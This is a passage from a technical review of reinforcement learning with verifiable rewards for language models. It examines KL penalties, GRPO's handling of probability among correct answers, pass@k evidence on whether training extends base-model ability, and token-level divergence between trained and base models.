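These values of β do not apply directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group. If two of the eight answers in a group are right, rescaling widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2.3, so a β of 0.04 restrains the policy about as much as 0.017 would with the raw reward. GRPO also applies the penalty token by token, whereas the formula uses one divergence for the whole response.

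The rescaling has a larger effect once every answer is right. If seven responses in a group earn 0.9 and one mixed response earns 1.0, the mixed response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer among seven wrong ones. A small difference in reward then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong, so mixing could overtake clean English far sooner than in the table.

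Statisticians have long known a similar result for regression, where stopping gradient descent early gives roughly the same fit as ridge regression, which penalises the size of the solution. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends this to supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained network, where the sum of the step sizes determines the strength of the equivalent penalty. The best stopping time can be calculated only under ideal theoretical conditions, so the paper's experiments use held-out data to decide when to stop.

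For reinforcement learning, the main experimental evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It trained policies against a proxy reward model and scored them with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. Across different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier. The paper describes this effect as "akin to early stopping" but warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

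The match was not complete, because the penalised runs had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, which the experimenters could not explain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the higher proxy reward as a sign that the penalty produces a different policy, but concludes that the choice between a penalty and early stopping probably matters little, as long as something limits the divergence. Both works concern learned reward models. With a checker, a trainer has less reason to stop early, because accuracy does not fall the way a gold score does when a run goes on too long.

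### The ordinary gradient favours responses that are already likely

Language-model training does not use the natural gradient. With one logit θ per response, the ordinary gradient of the average reward is

∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

The factor πᵢ is there because a response affects the update only when the policy samples it. If two responses earn the same reward, their logits grow at rates proportional to their probabilities, so dθᵢ/dθⱼ = exp(θᵢ)/exp(θⱼ). Rearranging gives exp(−θᵢ) dθᵢ = exp(−θⱼ) dθⱼ, which means that

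exp(−θᵢ) − exp(−θⱼ) = constant

If each starting logit in the example is the logarithm of its response's starting probability, exp(−θ) starts at 1/0.20 = 5 for clean English and 1/0.01 = 100 for mixing. The difference between the two values stays at 95, so when the value for clean English has fallen to 1, the value for mixing has fallen only to 96. The ratio between their probabilities has then grown from 20:1 to 96:1, even though both responses always earned full reward.

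The sum of all three logits also stays constant, which is enough to work out the rest of the path. The probability of mixing first rises to about 1.3 per cent while wrong answers are falling, then drops below its starting value. When wrong answers have fallen to 2.5 per cent, clean English is about 230 times as likely as mixing, which has a probability of 0.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent under multiplicative updates at the same accuracy.

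Lochab and colleagues derive the same effect for GRPO. For two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, log(π₁/π₂) grows on average by η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂) per update, where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response and K is the number of responses sampled. The gap therefore widens faster as it gets larger. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe the full distribution. Most of the probability ended up on the output that was most likely at the start.

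Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, reach a similar formula, in which the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability. But they conclude that longer training can undo the narrowing that happens early on. In their toy example, a common answer earns a reward, a rarer answer earns a larger one and a third earns nothing. With two samples per step, the common answer first rises at the expense of the unrewarded one while the rare answer barely moves. Once the common answer levels off, the rare answer gets a positive advantage when it is occasionally sampled, the common answer gets a negative one, and the rare answer takes over.

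That recovery depends on the rare answer receiving a higher reward, which doesn't happen when a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1. Yao and colleagues justify the difference by noting that the importance ratio in the objective scales each reward, but this ratio measures how far a probability has changed since sampling, not the quality of the answer.

When rewards do differ, training can still take a long time to favour the better-rewarded behaviour. In the example where mixing earns 1.0 and clean English 0.9, suppose nearly all answers are right and mixing has a probability of 0.5 per cent. The ordinary gradient then shifts the ratio toward mixing at about a hundredth of the speed of the multiplicative update. It therefore gives more protection against rare behaviour with a small reward advantage than a calculation based on ηt suggests.

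### Chance in finite samples

Both calculations assume that each response contributes to the update in exact proportion to its probability, but real training recipes sample only a small group of responses. If a policy writes correct answers in each of two styles 40 per cent of the time and wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, the two styles appear equally often in only about 16 per cent of groups of eight. In the rest, one style is reinforced more by chance, and the next group is sampled from a policy that already favours that style.

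Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, a model in which someone draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early luck shapes the final mixture. In their simulation, GRPO collapsed onto one arbitrary correct output even when all the correct outputs started with equal probability.

A KL penalty toward a fixed base model counteracts this drift, but only weakly at the values of β that reasoning recipes use. Suppose an always-correct policy has drifted from 20:1 to 5:1 in favour of clean English, increasing its divergence from the base model from 1.56 to 1.66. If a right answer is worth 1, this increase lowers the objective by about 0.02 with β at 0.2 and by about 0.0001 with β at 0.001. Early stopping limits the time in which drift can build up but does not correct it.

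Sampling can also distort the split when the penalty is in place. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified setting in which training draws one set of responses from the base model, credits only the correct ones in that set, and then finds the penalised optimum. Correct responses that the base model produces more often are more likely to get credit, which they call selection bias. In the example, a set of 64 responses contains at least one mixed solution about 47 per cent of the time. With β at 0.2, the optimum keeps the 20:1 ratio if the set contains a mixed solution; otherwise training treats mixing as wrong, and the ratio becomes about 3,000:1.

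They also show that, if every correct response gets credit, each gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. They call this reinforcement bias and count it as a second cause of lost diversity. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that any imbalance must arise during training, because the penalised optimum keeps the base model's ratios. This interpretation fits the example better, since clean English gains more probability than mixing does but is no more dominant among the correct answers than it was in the base model.

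### Replacing the base model as tie-breaker

Several groups have changed the objective to specify how a policy should divide its probability among correct answers, but they disagree about the right division. *LAD* (2026) trains the policy to match a distribution derived from the advantages, and Lochab and colleagues describe the result as preserving the proportions of the previous policy. The method does not maximise the expected advantage, on the grounds that doing so concentrates probability on a few responses and suppresses other valid reasoning.

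Gai and colleagues subtract a multiple γ of the base model's log probability from the reward for correct responses. Under their formula for the optimum, the probability of a correct response is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 − γ/β. With γ at half of β, the 20:1 ratio shrinks to about 4.5:1, and with γ equal to β, all correct responses become equally likely. They change the reward only for correct responses because an entropy bonus on all responses helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions per question, but hurt on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

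Lochab and colleagues aim to split probability evenly among correct solutions. They argue that an even split minimises the worst-case loss if some of those solutions later stop working, and that it is optimal when a small entropy bonus breaks the tie between policies with equal reward. Their method, UCPO, keeps the total credit that GRPO gives to the correct responses in a group but shifts some of it to the less likely ones.

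One experiment compared UCPO with GRPO on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with the KL coefficient at zero. It measured pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 for Qwen2.5-7B was 68.4 per cent with GRPO and 73.2 per cent with UCPO, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed at about 34 per cent. The other two models gained about 3.5 points each on pass@64, though the smallest lost two points on a single attempt. The way training divides probability among correct answers therefore affects how many problems real models solve within 64 attempts, and GRPO's default division does not solve the most.

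However, an even split may not always be the right target. In the example, it would produce mixed-language solutions half the time. Lochab and colleagues are interested in distinct lines of reasoning, but UCPO weights each sampled response by how unlikely it is, which doesn't distinguish a rare argument from a rare writing habit. The base model's ratios do, at least roughly, because they reflect how people usually write.

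### Shared weights

A real language model does not have a separate logit for every response, so an update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probability of others, including answers to other prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests how much this matters by counting the training questions a model solves at least once during a run and comparing that count with the base model's. If training on one question had no effect on the others, reinforcement learning should never fall behind the base model, because it can only make correct answers to a given question more likely. In the experiments, however, the trained model eventually solved fewer questions than the base model. Its answers were also less varied, especially on questions it had not yet solved.

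Shared weights can also make training favour clean English or mixing, even though a correct answer earns the same reward in either style. Suppose that, of the 0.79 probability of a wrong answer, 0.78 is in clean English and 0.01 is mixed. Mixed attempts then succeed half the time, and clean ones about 20 per cent of the time. If the weights that control the choice of language can change faster than those that control problem-solving, training pushes the model toward mixing across many prompts. If mixed attempts had failed more often than clean ones, training would push it toward clean English. The base model still influences the outcome, through the success rate of each style as well as the ratio between them.

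### When a weak base model leads to a poor optimum

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) represent a chain of thought as a series of steps, and at each step the model chooses one of several skills it already has. Training rewards only the final result and uses no KL penalty, which they say would limit the model's ability to adapt. They define a choice's task-advantage ratio as the probability of success when the model makes that choice divided by the probability of success when it doesn't. They prove that the expected update reinforces a choice if its ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1.

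If the right choice has a ratio above 1 by some fixed margin at every step, and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1, training finds the right sequence. The proof's bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the number of steps, and is larger when the base model rarely makes the right choice. For a target error of 10 per cent, lowering the base model's chance of a right choice from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound more than a hundredfold. The margin depends on the problem. When each right step improves the odds of a correct final answer, the margin can stay constant as the chain grows. In a parity problem, where a wrong selection of bits still gives the right answer half the time, the margin halves with every extra bit.

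A simple example of failure uses two symbols, 1 and 2. The prompt is one of them, chosen at random, and the model writes two more. The checker always accepts "1, 1" but accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Always writing "1, 1" is therefore the perfect strategy, while always writing "2, 2" succeeds half the time.

Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. Writing 1 succeeds if the other step is also 1, which has probability p. Writing 2 succeeds if the other step is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only when p is above 1/3. A base model that starts with p at 0.4 learns to write 1 every time and always succeeds, while one that starts at 0.3 learns to write 2 every time and succeeds half the time. More training does not help the second model, because each update lowers p and so increases the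 advantage of writing 2.

This trap arises because the model chooses step by step. If it instead had one logit for each complete response and used multiplicative updates, "1, 1", with an average reward of 1, would overtake "2, 2", with an average reward of 0.5, from any starting point. From p = 0.3, it would do so at ηt of about 3.4. Barzilai and colleagues present their model as an abstraction of fine-tuning, with a fixed set of skills, and they leave open whether anyone can measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

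A KL penalty toward the base model would not keep the run that starts at 0.3 from moving toward the poor optimum. The penalty has no gradient at the start, so the first update still moves toward writing 2. The penalty would only stop the policy sooner, between the base model and that optimum.

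## Whether training can reach answers the base model almost never gives

In the two-symbol example, the model that starts with p at 0.3 writes the perfect answer in 9 per cent of its first attempts, and training still moves it away from that answer. A base model that almost never writes a correct answer has a different problem, because training may never have a correct sample to reward.

### Nominal and effective support

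The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model's nominal support contains every possible response, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. Its effective support, the set of responses that turn up in a realistic number of samples, is much smaller.

Suppose a base model gives a certain type of correct response to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 samples has about a 0.16 per cent chance of containing one, and 1,000 groups have about an 80 per cent chance. If the model gives the response once in a billion attempts, the chance over the same 16,000 samples is about 0.0016 per cent, and an even chance of seeing one would require nearly 700 million samples.

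The formula for the optimal policy does not account for this limit. With β at 0.04 and a reward of 1 for a right answer, it multiplies the odds of being right by exp(25), or about 72 billion, which would raise the one-in-a-billion response to a probability of about 98.6 per cent. But a real run can only reinforce responses it samples, and when all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a blind spot in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, because the questions a model most needs to learn from give it no signal. Before training, some recipes, such as Mistral's for Magistral, remove questions the model never solves.

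When a rare success appears, it gets a large advantage, +3.87 if it is the only success in a group of 16. The 1,000 groups can come from different prompts, as long as the prompts call for a similar kind of answer.

### Learning from other prompts

Because all prompts share the same weights, training on questions the model sometimes gets right can raise the probability of answers it has never sampled. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this with a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right independently with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Single-step questions, which it gets right 30 per cent of the time, give training plenty of successes to reinforce. If that training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the five-step problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about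 0.168, even though the model was never rewarded for a five-step problem.

The same arithmetic applies to much rarer answers. A solution with 17 such steps initially appears in about one in a billion samples. If the probability of each step rises to 0.7, the solution appears in about one in 430, which is often enough for direct training to find it.

Wang and colleagues generated calculations in four algebraic systems that pretraining text was unlikely to cover. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

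Their conclusion that training creates a new capability depends on how they define one. They treat a problem as out of reach if the model's success rate is below about 2.3 per cent, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. The success rate on the five-step problem, 0.24 per cent, is well below that threshold, but a model with that rate would still solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27 per cent of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92 per cent of the time. With 1,024 attempts, the same improvement looks like making an existing answer more common. Much of the dispute over whether RLVR extends a model's ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

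### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of success on a question is s, its expected pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large k approximates the share of questions within the model's effective support.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. For example, if training raises a model's success rate from 30 to 95 per cent on one question and lowers it from 2 to 0.1 per cent on another, average pass@1 rises from 16 to about 48 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7 to about 61 per cent. Wang and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off because training maximises the average reward over all questions, so it can weaken some skills while improving others.

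A fair comparison gives the trained model and the base model the same number of attempts, k. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often compare a trained model's success over many attempts with a base model's success over one or five. Part of the apparent gain then comes from the extra attempts.

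### Base models overtake trained models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained counterparts, giving both the same number of attempts per question, up to 1,024. For mathematics, they used purely pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with the versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo team had trained with GRPO. They also tested DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. For code and for questions about images, they started from models that were already fine-tuned. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

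The trained models scored higher at small k. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the results for code and images followed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model led by nearly 30 points at small k, but the base model eventually overtook it.

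The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model had not. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, without a KL term, on 2,000 competition problems. They tracked pass@k on those problems and on 821 held-out problems from the same source.

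| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. After 150 steps it had fallen by less than one point, though, and on MATH500 the trained model was then ahead of the base model (97.2 against 96.2 per cent). In this experiment, the base model's advantage at large k was small at first and grew as training continued.

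Two further experiments tested possible causes of the gap. When the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its entropy, or randomness, matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but the gap remained. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@128, even though that run was shorter. The effective support calculation predicts this, because a larger group is more likely to include a rare success.

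Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it already had and does not teach it new ones. As evidence, they report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked only two problems.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once within a fixed sampling budget. A question that only the trained model solves is a gain, and one that only the starting model solves is a loss.

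The main case is ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run by NVIDIA that starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned that model on R1's chains of thought, so it is not purely pretrained. On 3,404 questions, with budgets of 8,192 attempts for mathematics and 2,048 for everything else, ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its starting model both solved 2,388. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, 39 of them outside mathematics, and missed 175 that the starting model solved. Losses also exceeded gains for the other seven trained models in the comparison, although some of the larger models lost only a handful of questions overall.

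Chance explains some of these changes. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, nearly half the time the results will show one model solving it and the other failing. But chance produces gains and losses equally often, so it can't account for 175 losses against 48 gains.

A large gain in accuracy can be weak evidence that training has expanded effective support. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which neighbouring points must get different colours, a ProRL model solved 96 per cent of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. The gain is still valuable in practice, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is right, and a user without a checker cannot tell which of 2,048 answers to trust.

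On other tasks, the base model overtook the trained model when both had more attempts. When counting the legs of a list of animals, the trained model scored 28 per cent to the base model's 4 per cent with one attempt, but 30 per cent to the base model's 40 per cent with 1,024 attempts.

In a separate DAPO run from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number of OlympiadBench questions lost also rose, from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. Pass@256 on this set of olympiad problems fell from 88.00 to 79.70 per cent over the 300 steps.

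Wu and colleagues prove that if training applied the formula for the optimal policy to each question separately, pass@k could not fall at any k, because the probability of every correct response would grow by the same factor. The losses in pass@k must therefore come from the ways real training departs from the formula. Two likely causes are shared weights, which let training on one question change the answer to another, and updates based on small samples, which can drop correct answers by chance.

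### Supervised training from the same model

A model can learn outside solutions by imitation without first sampling them itself. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset of about 103,000 problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. At 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the base model's coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO widened it on the two AIME sets and narrowed it on the other four.

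On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8 per cent of problems with one attempt, against 36.0 for the supervised model. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9 per cent, the starting model 63.2 and the DAPO model 55.2. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast with a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, which had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

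The supervised runs show that these small models can learn to solve more questions. They don't show that reward alone could have produced the same improvement, because the written solutions contain information that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't.

### Comparing a recipe that keeps the KL penalty with one that drops it

ProRL keeps a KL penalty toward a reference model that it resets periodically, while DAPO has no KL term. Wu and colleagues tested both on mathematics, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but their results are not a clean test of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of questions solved before and after training. The ProRL model is the first version, ProRL-1.5B-v1.

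| Benchmark | ProRL, 8,192 attempts | DAPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 93.3 → 83.3 | 83.3 → 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0 → 73.3 | 70.0 → 66.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100 → 100 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| MATH500 | 99.6 → 99.4 | 99.2 → 97.8 |
| Minerva | 71.7 → 63.6 | 62.5 → 58.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 92.7 → 89.3 | 88.0 → 79.7 |

ProRL lost less on OlympiadBench and MATH500, DAPO lost less on Minerva and AIME 2025, and they tied on the other two benchmarks. Even a consistent advantage for ProRL would have been hard to interpret, because the budgets differ by a factor of 32, and a larger budget makes losses harder to detect on questions whose correct answers have become rare but not impossible. The runs also differ in length and training data. Wu and colleagues concede that they compare complete recipes, and that identifying which component causes gains or losses would take experiments that change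 one component at a time.

Yue and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. They added a KL term with β at 0.001 to their GRPO recipe and changed nothing else. Pass@1 stayed similar, but pass@128 was much lower. This goes against the usual reasoning that a penalty holding the policy near its base model should preserve the base model's variety. The drop is also surprisingly large. In the earlier example of drift between two writing styles, a coefficient of 0.001 changed the objective by only about 0.0001. A term that weak seems unlikely to reduce coverage so much by itself, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the drop.

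### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that compares only final answers will accept a lucky guess, and a large k gives a model many chances to make one. A model that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have about a 23 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, about 64 per cent in 1,024 attempts, and almost 100 per cent in 8,192 attempts.

Base models may benefit more from lucky guesses because their answers vary more. Over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, Wu and colleagues measured an average answer entropy of 2.15 for ProRL's starting model and 1.24 for the trained one. A model that gives a wider range of wrong answers has more chances to hit the right number by accident, so some of the base models' lead at large k may come from guessing.

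Yue and colleagues tested this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such questions it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six questions, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 still crossed in the same way.

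Code is also a useful check because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in code. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, Wu and colleagues counted 21 losses and 10 gains for ProRL-1.5B-v1.

So guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the objection is stronger for results that allow the most attempts. The hand checks covered a few dozen questions and at most 1,024 attempts, while Wu and colleagues used up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics and accepted answers by each benchmark's own rules. They acknowledge that even rare false passes can matter at that scale. Tu and colleagues report that a stricter version of pass@k, which also requires valid reasoning, often shows larger gains from RLVR than the answer-only version.

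Checkers can also understate the base model's ability by rejecting right answers in the wrong format. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, the starting model sometimes put spaces between the letters of a correct palindrome or wrote a fraction in a notation the checker did not accept. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym tasks and usually used the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more ways of writing an answer before they compared the models. Without those changes, the comparison would have counted some improvements in formatting as improvements in reasoning.

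### Evidence that training can extend ability

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the dispute as still open. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a literature review, takes a middle position, that RL mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems the base model already solves but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

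ProRL made one of the best-known claims for expansion. Tu and colleagues summarise it as finding that long training with a KL penalty and periodic resets produced solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model started out weak. Four people worked on both ProRL and *The Invisible Leash?*, which makes the latter's mostly negative count harder to dismiss as the work of a rival group.

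That later study does not refute the whole claim. On nine Reasoning Gym tasks the starting model eventually matched ProRL, but on three others it had not caught up at the largest number of attempts tested. For graph colouring with 20 points, the trained model solved 88 per cent in one attempt and the starting model solved none. At 4,096 attempts the starting model reached 90 per cent and was still improving steeply, so it might well have caught up with more samples.

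Boxnet, a task whose answers must follow a structured data format, is a better case. The trained model led 44.3 to 30.8 per cent at 4,096 attempts and 49.2 to 34.5 per cent at 16,384, so quadrupling the attempts did not narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already do some of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' account, or made it better at producing a complete answer in the required format.

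### Mazes the base model never solves

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* that mathematics and code are poor places to look for new abilities because pretraining text already covers them well. They instead used mazes shown as images, where the model must list the moves (up, down, left or right) from the start to the goal. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, with GRPO on mazes of at most five moves and two turns.

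On mazes with at least five moves or at least two turns, the starting model's pass@k stayed at or near zero, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved some of these mazes, including ones with six or seven moves, longer than any it had trained on. It failed on mazes of eight moves or more. Its scores on two benchmarks of real street and transit maps also improved.

Even 512 failures on one maze don't prove that the model can't solve it, because a success rate of up to about 0.6 per cent is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Guessing five moves at random would solve a five-move maze once in 1,024 tries on average, and at least once in 512 tries about 39 per cent of the time. The starting model's score was near zero, below that 39 per cent, so its answers were evidently concentrated on wrong paths. Perhaps it misread the images or the meaning of the moves. Correcting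 a consistent mistake like that could let the model solve many more mazes, which may be why the gains carried over to longer paths.

Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake, because a right-or-wrong reward might never have given the model anything to learn from. The training set also contained one-move and two-move mazes, some of which the starting model could already solve. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its effective support when the reward gives credit for intermediate steps. It is weaker evidence for recipes that check only the final answer.

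### Longer training and outside help

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. Coverage first shrinks while the policy reinforces the answers it already samples often, then grows as rarer answers become more likely. In their toy example, a rare answer with a higher reward eventually becomes more likely than a common one. By their measure, coverage at a budget of k samples expands when training raises a correct response's probability above about 1/k. They leave the KL penalty and clipping out of the analysis.

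The measured runs do not yet show coverage shrinking and then growing. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, coverage kept falling through 450 steps. In the DAPO run from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIME 2025 coverage rose from 70.0 to 73.3 per cent by step 150 and then fell to 66.7 by step 300. This is the opposite order, although the rise is only one problem and the fall two. Runs of a few hundred steps may be too short to reach the growth stage. ProRL trained for much longer and still lost more questions than it gained, but without a series of checkpoints we can't tell whether its coverage had begun to recover.

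Cai and colleagues (2026) address this problem by fine-tuning the model on a few solutions from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sample the current model up to 256 times per question to find questions it rarely or never solves. They choose 20 questions near the boundary of what it can solve, fine-tune it on the teacher's solutions to them, and then continue with GRPO. The idea is that a few examples can make the model sample a missing method often enough for reward to strengthen it.

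They tested this on five starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some purely pretrained and some already fine-tuned. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. These results support Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the standard recipe doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve, but show that training can extend it when the data includes outside solutions. Because the teacher's examples and the choice of questions changed together with the reinforcement learning, the gain can't be credited to reward alone.

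## How far reward-only training moves a model from its base

How far training moves a model from its base depends on what one measures. Mistral dropped the KL penalty partly because its policy ended up far from the starting model even with the penalty in place. But when a team at Alibaba compared trained models with their base models token by token, most predictions had hardly changed. Both findings can be right, because a response thousands of tokens long can be very unlikely under the base model even if the two models agree on nearly every token in it.

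### KL divergence, token ranks and weights

The most common measure is the KL divergence on the trained model's own outputs. For whole responses, it is a sum over tokens:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π₀(·|y₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

Here y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before token t, and the average runs over texts that the trained model writes. Because the sum grows with length, a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response. The per-token average doesn't show whether the drift is spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Because the trained model writes the texts, the divergence barely reflects responses it has stopped giving. A policy that drops half of the base model's probability, as in the earlier example, has a divergence of only 0.7.

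A simpler measure is a token's rank. If the trained model's most likely next token ranked second in the base model, training raised the probability of an option that was already plausible. But rank doesn't show how much a probability changed. Two tokens that move from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51 swap ranks with almost no effect on behaviour, while a token that rises from 55 to 99 per cent stays first.

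Researchers can also measure how far, or in what direction, the weights themselves have moved. This needs no prompts, but it is a poor guide to behaviour, since some weights can change a lot without affecting the output and others affect it strongly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested several measures of change on a small image classifier to see which best predicted how much of an old task it forgot while learning a new one. KL divergence from the base model to the trained one accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and the reverse KL, which training recipes penalise, accounted for 93 per cent. The three measures of weight change accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent.

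### Most next-token predictions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares trained models with their base token by token. Its main comparison uses two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model: DAPO's, which was trained without a KL penalty, and one that the SimpleRL-Zoo team trained with GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. At each position in these answers, Meng and colleagues gave the base model the same preceding text and compared its next-token probabilities with the trained model's.

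They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the average. A position counted as highly divergent if its value was above 0.1, which is a large change. In a choice between two tokens, for example, the probability of one would have to rise from 20 per cent to about 63 per cent to reach 0.1.

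Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO's model and more than 98 per cent for the SimpleRL model. It was largest near the start of a response, where the model picks an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. Digits and operators mostly changed little. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions, but it was unchanged in most of its appearances, so divergence depends more on context than on the word itself.

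Even where the trained and base models disagreed strongly, the trained model's top choice was usually one the base model already ranked highly. At these positions, it matched the base model's top choice about 30 per cent of the time, and was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's top choices there had a probability below 1 per cent under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

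The gap between the two recipes is consistent with the idea that DAPO's looser clipping and missing KL term let the policy move further. But the models also differ in training data and other settings, so we can't tell from the gap which of the two matters. Meng and colleagues tested the clipping more cleanly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the upper bound. With the bound at 0.2 instead of 0.28, fewer positions changed, but the most divergent ones changed more, and the policy's entropy ended up lower. The looser bound more often promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model. Most predictions stayed close to the base model in both runs, even though neither had a KL term.

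These percentages are biased toward agreement because the base model predicts each token from text the trained model has already written. Once a response has opened with a particular plan, both models may agree on how to carry it out, even if the base model would seldom have opened that way.

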